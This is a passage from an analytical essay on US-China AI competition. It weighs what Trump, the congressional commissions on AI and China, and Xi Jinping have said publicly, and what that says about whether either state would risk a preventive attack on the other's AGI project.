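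Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, counted three times in nine days of January 2026 that Trump claimed such a lead, and rated the last claim half true. The experts Tuquero consulted agreed that the United States led, but most measured the lead in months. One analysis found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated that Chinese companies took six to 18 months to match the best new American model. Sacks himself had said in June 2025 that Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Trump has kept making the claim, including in an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*.

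If Trump believes this, he should see little reason to attack. In the opening example, with q at 0.4, bombing the rival's project was worthwhile if the leader stood to lose more than 93.75. If a president thinks there is only a one in ten chance that China will overtake the United States and use its lead to do the feared damage, and the other numbers are unchanged, the loss would have to exceed 375, four times as much. The theory of preventive war leads to a similar conclusion, since Trump says the American lead will last.

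The claim could also be bluster, meant to reassure investors and voters even if the president privately worries that the lead is slipping. When Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026, he said that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", which suggests that he thinks the US could lose it by adopting the wrong policy. Bessent, too, evidently thinks that China could get ahead. But neither man described an approaching moment after which China could no longer be stopped.

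The size of the lead matters less than what the leading country could do with it. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman asks what could happen in the months between an American AGI and a Chinese one that would put the first country in a completely different position. Few officials have tried to answer this question. One possible answer is an intelligence explosion, but Sacks and Krishnan dismissed that idea in 2025, and Trump talks about jobs and growth.

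Trump's boasting is evidence of low fear in Washington, but it could raise fear in Beijing. If Chinese officials take him literally, he has told them that the winner of the race gets everything, that America is far ahead and that he will accept no international limits. Those are three of the beliefs that would make an attack on an American project look rational.

### The new name

Trump announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", when it was actually amazing. The Western Journal's *Trump Attempts to Officially Give AI a New 'Much More Accurate' Name* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the new name "sounds much better". The reasons he gave were about the wording, and did not include a prediction that superintelligence, in the researchers' sense,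 would arrive soon.

Trump had wanted a new name for AI for more than a year. In his "Winning the AI Race" speech in July 2025, he said he disliked anything artificial, called the technology "pure genius" and asked for someone to change the name. In the days before the UN speech, he polled his followers on alternatives. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*, he dropped "Supreme Intelligence" because it was losing badly, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court, and then offered a choice between "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". The poll suggests that he was looking for a better name for AI rather than trying to describe a specific future technology.

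His later use of the term supports the same reading. At the APEC summit, he said that Americans had just invented super intelligence, so he was evidently talking about AI that already exists. He has also predicted that AI might make up as much as 25 per cent of the American economy. That would be an enormous industry, but people who expect an intelligence explosion usually predict that the economy itself will become many times larger.

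The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). By November, the White House website listed "Lead the World in SI" first among its priorities, although the same menu still linked to AI.gov. Trump has been using the word for the AI products he praises, so the renaming is poor evidence that he believes in superintelligence in the researchers' sense. It may still affect what he hears, since an adviser who warns him about "superintelligence" now has to explain that the word means something else.

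Trump has called the danger of humans losing control of AI a hoax, but he has not said the same about the danger of China using AI to dominate the United States. The MAIM argument treats these dangers as separate, and a leader can dismiss the first and still fear the second. His dismissal of AI doom therefore also leaves open whether he would risk war over a rival's AGI project.

### Why public words are weak evidence

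American officials choose their public words about AI for their effect, usually on several audiences at once. Trump's September posts appeared about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when AI was becoming less popular. In Gallup's July poll, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and only 9 per cent thought the opposite. By telling voters that only China gained from opposition to data centres, Trump gave them a patriotic reason to accept something they increasingly disliked.

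Officials are also addressing the technology companies, which supply some of their language. Axios observed in 2025 that the calls to beat China came largely from inside the industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. An official who repeats these calls may be trying to keep the support of companies that promise to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

Chinese officials also hear these statements. Bessent said that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". If he thinks an American lead improves his bargaining position, he has a reason to describe it as large whether or not he believes it is. A president also has reasons to sound friendly before and during a summit, so Trump may have spoken mildly in Shenzhen partly because of his hosts.

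Saying that whoever wins AI wins is only weak evidence that a president believes America's survival depends on the AI race. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the president believes this. A president who did would very probably use the slogan, with a probability of say 90 per cent, but one who cared only about growth might use it too, perhaps with a probability of 60 per cent. Hearing it should then raise the observer's estimate from 20 to only about 27 per cent. A statement that half of the presidents with this belief would make, but only 5 per cent of the others, would raise the estimate to about 71 per cent.

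To be that informative, a statement would have to harm the speaker's interests in some way. A president might tell AI companies to accept heavy losses for national security, or admit that China had pulled ahead. He might also name a specific Chinese achievement, such as fully automated AI research, and say that the United States would disable any project that reached it. Such a warning would alarm markets and start a crisis with a major trading partner, so a president who saw AI mainly as a source of growth would have good reason not to give it. The warning would be even stronger evidence if the defence secretary and the intelligence chiefs repeated it, and if the president gave it to both friendly and hostile audiences.

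Silence about force is also ambiguous, because a government planning covert sabotage would not announce it, and a president might not consider a military attack until intelligence officials reported an emergency. But a threat can deter only a rival that knows about it. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that the major powers already deter each other from seeking superintelligence, Washington would have to be communicating its threat privately, since it doesn't appear in these public statements.

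Private records would therefore be better evidence than speeches. Biden's 2024 memorandum has a classified annex that covers, among other things, countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex could show whether his administration had considered anything stronger than export controls and cyber defence. The most useful record from 2026 might be an account of Trump's dinner with Xi in Shenzhen. According to Freedom Bunker's *Any Pretty Woman That Comes From China* (2026), Trump said that they had talked about AI all evening, but he did not say whether either leader had named something that the other must not build.

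## US commissions' framing of AI competition with China

Two commissions appointed by Congress have done much to present AI as a contest with China. Such commissions consist of former officials, executives and academics who study a problem and advise Congress. They can hold hearings and publish recommendations, but they cannot pass laws, fund their proposals or command the armed forces.

The first, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was temporary. Congress created it in 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote the MAIM proposal, chaired it. Serving under him were executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which stood to gain if the government bought more AI.

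The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a permanent body that Congress created in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken explained that congressional staff deal with the most immediate problems, while the commission looks for problems that are not yet in the headlines. A body with that job will tend to issue warnings before the evidence is firm. The USCC also has a reputation for hawkish advice.

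### The 2021 report and its private successor

Schmidt's commission warned in its final report, published in March 2021, that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China had the power, talent and ambition to take the lead within a decade. Much of the evidence was public, including Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the plan still features in "practically every Congressional briefing" on Chinese AI. The plan proves Beijing's ambition but is little evidence of whether China could build AGI or what Beijing would do with it.

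The commissioners expected that if the United States fell behind, its armed forces would lose their technical edge, its society would suffer more cyberattacks and disinformation, and authoritarian governments would shape how the world used AI. These were serious losses of security and primacy, but the commissioners did not forecast that a Chinese lead would end the United States as an independent country. They wrote mostly about the narrower AI systems of the time. They rejected the comparison with the race to the moon because AI is a field of technologies rather than a single achievement.

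In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and keeping American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. It wanted the armed forces ready to fight with AI by 2025. The commission did not recommend attacking Chinese AI projects, and it proposed talks with China and Russia about preventing AI from causing a crisis, as well as a public commitment that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

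Congress put many of the commission's smaller proposals into its annual defence bills. In 2022 it approved about $52 billion for the chip industry, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. The commission had argued for both, but so had others, and a pandemic chip shortage had already made the subsidies popular. Spending on non-defence AI research stayed far below $32 billion. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the commission had proposed.

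The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became head of the project. It is a private non-profit organisation, so Congress does not appoint its leaders or have to respond to its advice. Its 2022 report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, argued that the years from 2025 to 2030 would probably decide the contest. It described a scenario in which an authoritarian state controlled the world's digital infrastructure and the production of critical technologies. This scenario is bleaker than the commission's, but the harm comes from dominance of several industries at once, over years. The project mainly recommended investment and closer cooperation between government and industry. It later proposed a military strategy, Offset-X, to deter China or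 defeat it in a war by adopting new technology faster.

Schmidt went further in 2025 when he co-wrote the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal, but he did so as a private citizen, and the commission had recommended nothing like it.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The first recommendation in the November 2024 *Recommendations* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before others.

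The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. This inconsistency would have made it hard for Congress to tell when its programme had succeeded, and for intelligence agencies to tell when China's had.

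The recommendation itself cites no Chinese AGI programme. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners described the two countries as "neck and neck" across a range of critical technologies, with the leader varying from one to another, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* notes. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. According to ThePrint, when asked how the government could help, he suggested faster permits for data centres, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

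The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence "threadbare" and accused the commission of promoting a militarised race to superintelligence. He also repeated a remark that the commissioners' decision not to name their programme after Apollo was telling. Kuiken sees less difference between Apollo and the Manhattan Project, and in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) he described both as contracts with industry to reach a national objective. But a foreign government would read the two names very differently, because Apollo brought the US prestige while the Manhattan Project produced a weapon.

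Some evidence supports the commission. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, whose team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Chinese authors use the Chinese and English terms for AGI interchangeably. They concluded that both sides have "the same endgame" in mind. This counters the criticism that Chinese researchers mean something more modest by the term. But it does not show that Beijing is running a crash programme, and in 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

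Kuiken's argument did not depend on such evidence. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. The opening inequality shows why that assumption may be a reasonable basis for a research programme but a reckless one for an attack, which requires much stronger evidence of danger. With V at 100, a programme that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the danger is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. Bombing the rival's project, with C at 30 and s at 0.8, is worthwhile only above 37.5 per cent.

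The race may have other drawbacks, though. Schmidt and his MAIM co-authors opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in 2025 because they expected rivals to respond with sabotage. In a brief response to fears about losing control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

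AI was the subject of the USCC's top recommendation in 2024, but AGI was much less prominent a year later. The commission held six hearings for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), on subjects such as space, energy and Chinese manufacturing, and none had AI in its title. The USCC's summary of the report's topics mentions neither AI nor AGI. For quantum computing, the commissioners asked for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030. They wrote that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy and make breakthroughs in medicine, materials and energy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

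The commissioners still wanted tighter control of AI chips. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that they proposed renting advanced chips to foreign customers through the cloud instead of selling them, with tracking technology to stop diversion. They also wanted one agency to enforce both export controls and sanctions. Another of the ten main recommendations, on competition in AI and other advanced technologies, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it proposes, for example, sabotage or just more money for intelligence.

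The USCC research paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI but located China's advantage in the spread of open models through its factories. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, need less computing power to deploy. Chinese factories that adopt them generate industrial data that Chinese companies can use to improve their AI. *Two Loops* warns that even successful controls on the chips used for training might not stop this. If it is right, China's gains would come gradually and openly, across thousands of factories. They would create little pressure for a preventive attack, and destroying a small set of targets would not stop them.

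The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its bid to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia (2026) lists the report's main proposals on AI. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation before anyone could use them in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.

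The commissioners reported that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips but that Chinese chipmakers still lagged behind, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which cites CNBC. They thought the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls. By this account, the controls were working well enough to be worth improving rather than replacing with something more violent.

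The same report is more alarming about China in general. In *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, Gertz quotes its warnings about cyber operations against American infrastructure and influence campaigns that use AI. The report also says Xi's purges have produced the greatest concentration of war-making power in China since Mao. If so, a Chinese decision about attacking an American AI project would depend unusually heavily on Xi's view of the stakes.

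These reports draw on broader evidence than most think-tank papers because commissioners receive classified briefings from the intelligence agencies and the military, but their access to Chinese AI companies is poor. After a fact-finding trip to China, Kuiken said in a USCC press release that they had failed to get many of the meetings they wanted, including with some leading technology companies, and called this "itself a data point". The lack of meetings is evidence of distrust, but it also leaves the commissioners knowing less about what those companies are building.

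### What became of the AGI recommendation

As far as the public record shows, Congress has not created the Manhattan Project-style AGI programme that the USCC recommended in 2024. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called AI the next Manhattan Project, and when Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared its urgency to that of the original. But the mission aims to speed up scientific research using federal data and computing, not to acquire AGI before China does. Private companies still provide most of the money for the largest American models.

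Congress took a smaller step in the defence act of December 2025, telling the Pentagon to form a steering committee on future AI, including AGI, and to study rivals' progress towards it. Kuiken had wanted to act despite uncertainty, and these measures respond to that uncertainty. If the government had already concluded that preventing Chinese AGI was worth a war, it would probably have asked for more than a study.

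Export controls have moved closer to what the commission broadly wanted, but it is hard to credit the commission for the change. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) attribute that month's push in Congress for stricter controls to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department also acted in November to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Such access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The new rule treats foreign rental as a loophole, whereas a year earlier the commission had recommended renting chips through the cloud, presumably because a supplier can cut off a customer who misuses them.

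Congress also had limited room to set its own China policy. ICAS's *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* reports that Republican majorities preferred to work within the White House's policy while Trump was trying to stabilise relations with Beijing.

### A race is a cheaper commitment than a war

The commissions did more to make spending seem urgent than to persuade anyone that a Chinese AGI would be intolerable. They recommended funding, faster procurement, trade restrictions and better security. A legislator could support all of these while believing that losing the competition would, at worst, weaken the US economy and make its military less dominant. The 2024 recommendation comes closest to suggesting a worse outcome, through its definition of AGI and its use of the Manhattan Project as a model, but it does not explain what China would do to the United States with AGI.

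Their silence about force has some value as evidence, because the USCC discusses war in other contexts. In 2025 it asked the Pentagon to report on whether the United States could meet its legal obligations to Taiwan during simultaneous crises with Russia, Iran or North Korea, and it called for more money to achieve "space superiority" over the Chinese military. It made no comparable public request about stopping a Chinese AI project. But its legal mandate is to study the security effects of trade and economic relations, so commissioners may regard such plans as the responsibility of other parts of government.

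A call to race can weaken the argument for an attack. If Congress believes that enough money will keep the United States ahead, it has less reason to fear that China will gain a decisive lead, and q falls. The harder case is if the United States spends the money and China still builds AGI first. Stokes planned for that case, but neither commission has publicly said what the government should do in it.

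## Chinese leaders' stated views

Xi Jinping would largely decide whether China attacked an American AI project, and he speaks about AI far less often than Trump does. Much of what outsiders know of his views comes from readouts by the state news agency, Xinhua, which paraphrase him in the Party's formal language. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that Chinese officials say so little about AGI that foreigners resort to guessing, including that Beijing is hiding its own Manhattan Project. When official texts do mention AGI, translators disagree about what they mean.

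### One Chinese term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally "general artificial intelligence". In their interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang credit the term to Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misread "GAI". By this account the two terms began as names for the same idea, and Chinese authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. But *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so an official who uses the term may mean only an AI that can do more than one job.

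The best-known dispute is over the AI development plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in 2017. Its research topics include "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) notes that the plan uses the term only once, in passing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the same phrase as the start of a state effort to build AGI, and also cites the plan's call for AI with strong "generalization capabilities". The call for generalization is weak evidence, because AI researchers use the word for a model's ability to handle data it has not seen before, which even a simple image classifier needs. The phrase about models and theories is stronger evidence, but most AI systems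 in 2017 did one task each, so research on general-purpose models would have been ambitious even if nobody was aiming at human-level AI.

A later official text does little to clarify what the leaders meant by the term. After the readout of a 2023 Politburo meeting used it, the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, contrasted it with "specialised" AI, which can only complete specific tasks. Chan takes this as a sign that the leaders meant general-purpose AI. But the article also calls the technology "strong AI" and says that it can draw inferences as people do. Its example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to new tasks, which might describe a chatbot already on sale. The passages Chan quotes don't mention machines that outperform people at everything or improve themselves.

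### The April 2025 study session

Xi made his fullest known statement on AI on 25 April 2025, at a study session on the subject held by the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of Xinhua's readout, notes that these sessions take place roughly every six weeks. At each one, an outside expert lectures on one policy issue and Xi gives a speech. The only earlier session on AI was in October 2018.

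According to ChinaTalk, Party officials choose the expert for each session and work on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 said the preparation took over three months, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The sessions are therefore not open debates, and they mostly show what Xi wants other officials to think. A session can also precede drastic action. One in July 2023 was about governing the military, and nine generals were removed that December.

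The Politburo's lecturer in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a computer vision expert who has moved towards robotics and industrial automation. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw the choice as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the newest kinds of AI. Her comment appears in DigiChina's collection of specialists' views, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. But ChinaTalk reports that Zheng has named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of AI's three major challenges. Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. Either man could have discussed AGI with the Politburo, but the Party does not publish the lectures.

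According to Xinhua's summary of his speech, Xi wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software, so that it would have AI hardware and software under its own control. In the translation in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, he admitted that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. He also wanted AI put to use across the economy, where he thought China's abundant data, complete range of industries and large market gave it an advantage. ChinaTalk notes that applications received much more emphasis than in 2018.

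Xi called the dangers of AI "unprecedented" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, wrote in the DigiChina forum that no Chinese leader had used that word about AI before, but that Xi described no specific danger. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered risks from the most advanced systems.

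The readout does not mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models. It also does not mention the United States, although American export controls are an obvious reason to want Chinese chips.

Xi's statement on AI that sounds most like a call to race contains eight Chinese characters that translators have rendered differently. In CSIS's translation, Xi explains what China must do to "take the lead and gain an advantage". In CSET's, China must "seize this critical moment and win superiority", and the Jamestown Foundation's reads "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". An American official who read only the Jamestown version could easily conclude that Xi believed in a decisive moment, one of the beliefs that would make a preventive attack look rational.

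### AI Plus and the five-year plan

Four months after the session, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and public administration. Chan compares it to "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy that aimed to do the same with the internet, and says that "AI Plus" does not directly mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that it is still an AGI policy in effect, because it relies on large general models and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is a very broad use of the term, because a factory can use an agent to order spare parts without anyone expecting the agent to match a capable human at most other work.

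China's 15th five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for exploring paths to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence). The same sentence, quoted in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, first encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including agents, robots and swarms. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the plan as a central guide to Chinese policy through 2030. A participant in the online discussion complained that the 140-page plan gave less than half a sentence to the most important invention in history.

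Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan used the same Chinese words, so this is true only if they meant something else there. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* considers the mention of AGI notable, but infers from its brief, careful wording that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term applications. Much of the 15th Five-Year Plan's language on AI is taken almost word for word from AI Plus.

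The Chinese government cares about technological leadership. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that, in its plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But a government could make that promise because it wanted better factories, and AGI is only one of many goals the plan sets for officials.

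### Xi's remarks in 2026

Xi said more about AI in public during his two autumn meetings with Trump. At the White House on 24 September, he said that China and the United States compete in AI but have more reasons to cooperate, according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete in AI* (2026). He wanted each country to use its strengths "rather than guarding against each other". He also asked that the two countries work together against misuse and that humans keep control of the technology. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

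Xi repeated the point about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Human control can mean several things. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's account is broader and could also cover the fear that an advanced system would escape its makers' control.

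Xi spoke differently to other audiences that week. His *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026) presents large AI models as one of the region's successes and AI as a source of growth. In his *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC* (2026), given on the same day as his talks with Trump, he called AI an engine of growth and encouraged its "broad application" without warning about its dangers. A year earlier, in his *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* (2025), he told APEC leaders that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and offered to help narrow the gap between countries that have it and those that don't.

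| Date | Occasion | Benefits Xi named | Dangers Xi named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | New industries, faster science, an advantage in AI | "Unprecedented" but unspecified risks; weakness in core technology |
| November 2025 | APEC, South Korea | Well-being in all countries | A divide between countries with and without AI |
| 24 September 2026 | White House | Human progress | Misuse; loss of human control |
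| 19 November 2026 | APEC leaders, Shenzhen | Growth and industrial upgrading | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Talks with Trump, Shenzhen | None reported | Safety risks; loss of human control |

Xinhua's accounts of Xi's two meetings with Trump contain no comment by Xi on any particular American model or on the idea of an intelligence explosion. When journalists asked about Trump's new name for AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the advancement of AI "an ongoing process" and said that governments could seek consensus as it evolved, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This answer lets Beijing change its position later and does not commit it to any view of what American companies have built.

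Zee News' *US and China must ensure AI develops under ‘human control’* (2026) reports that before the Washington talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* (2026), an AFP report, says that he wrote afterwards that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence", and that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Trump is not a reliable guide to Xi's views, because he had rejected new limits on AI, while Xi had just said publicly that both countries were responsible for keeping it under human control.

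### Adoption or AGI

In the DigiChina forum, Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, cited the study session to argue that China believes it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without reaching AGI first. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute reaches the same conclusion in *China's AI Strategy* (2025), where he responds to a question from Harry Krejsa, an audience member at a Washington event. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and had heard American laboratories' predictions, he would find even a slight American lead "nearly intolerable", and he wondered why it had not done more to destabilise relations. Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers care much more about spreading AI through the economy. He cites a report from the 2024 session of China's legislature that most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal, although some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot"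 the year before.

Chan also cites the government's actions. If Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, he argues, it would have rushed to import as many Nvidia H200 chips as it could, taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stopped Chinese laboratories from giving away their best models. As of February 2026, he saw none of these things. He also doubts that Beijing is hiding an AGI programme, because it lets company founders talk about AGI constantly and state institutes put the term in their names.

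The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing pursues both AI adoption and AGI, since applications bring in money and political support while advanced research gives China control over the technology. Its best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 it published measures for "exploring new paths" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for developing it, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

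These programmes show that parts of the state will pay for work labelled AGI, but it is less clear what that work is. Chan finds that the local documents use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the same support for computing, data and applications. The institute in Beijing is a clearer sign of serious interest in AGI, but its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is not pursuing it by building ever larger language models. According to Geopolitechs, his main creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child who began by recognising toys in a small room and now does chores and deals with virtual relatives. Even if Beijing backs this work because it wants AGI, it is not obviously racing the American companies.

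The argument that China's leaders are directing a pursuit of AGI is weaker. The Jamestown Foundation says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and calls his 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal. This reading treats Xi's silence about AGI as an endorsement, so it is hard to see what he could have said that would count as evidence against central direction.

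Chinese companies are much more explicit. In autumn 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a 25-minute presentation on his company's route to AGI and then to superintelligence. Chan quotes him as saying that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve itself. He clearly meant more than general-purpose software, however the Chinese term is translated. The Jamestown Foundation cites the speech as evidence that the "Party-state" considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but Wu speaks for a company that sells AI and computing services and has a commercial reason to predict enormous demand. Zhu says that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money, although he too has an interest in promoting his own approach over theirs.

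The adoption reading fits Xi's published words better, though the local programmes and Wu's speech show that he could easily have heard the case for AGI. Even a government that badly wants a technology may not fear a rival getting it first. China has spent decades trying to build its own airliners, although Boeing's do not threaten the Chinese state. Whether Beijing would risk war depends less on whether it wants AGI than on what it thinks would happen if the United States had AGI and China did not.

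The most relevant evidence is Chan's observation that Chinese discussions of AGI rarely assume that the winner takes all. At a conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that once someone proves a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. A leader who believed this would expect an American lead to be short, which removes most of the reason for a preventive attack. But this belief is about ordinary technological competition, and Yao's examples were electric cars and manufacturing. If AI began to improve itself quickly, the country behind might not have time to copy anything.

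### Whether Beijing sees a threat to its survival

None of the official passages that either side cites describes an American AGI as a threat to Party rule or to the existence of the Chinese state. They call AI a "strategic technology", and Xi admits weaknesses in theory, chips and software. He sees dependence on foreign chips as a serious problem, but plans to address it through years of investment.

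Paul Triolo of the Asia Society comes closest to finding such a fear. He writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders increasingly sense that the United States means to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage over China and use it. He interprets Xi's call for Chinese chips as a response to what the leadership "likely sees as an existential threat from falling behind". If Triolo is right, Xi already holds most of the beliefs that would make an attack rational. But this is Triolo's inference, as the word "likely" shows, and a leader who only wanted protection from export controls would also have called for Chinese chips. Toner read the same document and found no sign of special interest in AGI.

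Military policy is also ambiguous. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan gives priority to preparing the armed forces for "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI, unmanned systems and networked information. Officers may want these capabilities because they expect AI to help win battles, without believing that it could disarm China in a single strike. The views of the Chinese military analysts who treated AlphaGo as part of American state power are more relevant, since they would presumably see an American company's AGI in the same way. But they were assessing who controls American AI, not whether China could survive it, and they do not decide whether China goes to war.

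Wagner and Zhou report that, below the leadership, Chinese national security experts and technical standards bodies increasingly refer to advanced AI risks, including existential ones. These warnings could reach Xi, but they would not necessarily make him more afraid of the United States, because a Chinese laboratory could also lose control of its AI. When Xi has raised human control of AI with Trump, he has asked for cooperation.

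### What silence can show

Xi's silence about an American AGI is strong evidence that he doesn't fear it only if he would probably have spoken had he been afraid. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Xi sees it as a threat to the Party's survival, and that a leader without this fear would stay silent 98 per cent of the time. If a fearful Xi would stay silent 80 per cent of the time, his silence lowers the observer's estimate only to about 17 per cent. If he would stay silent just 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 7 per cent.

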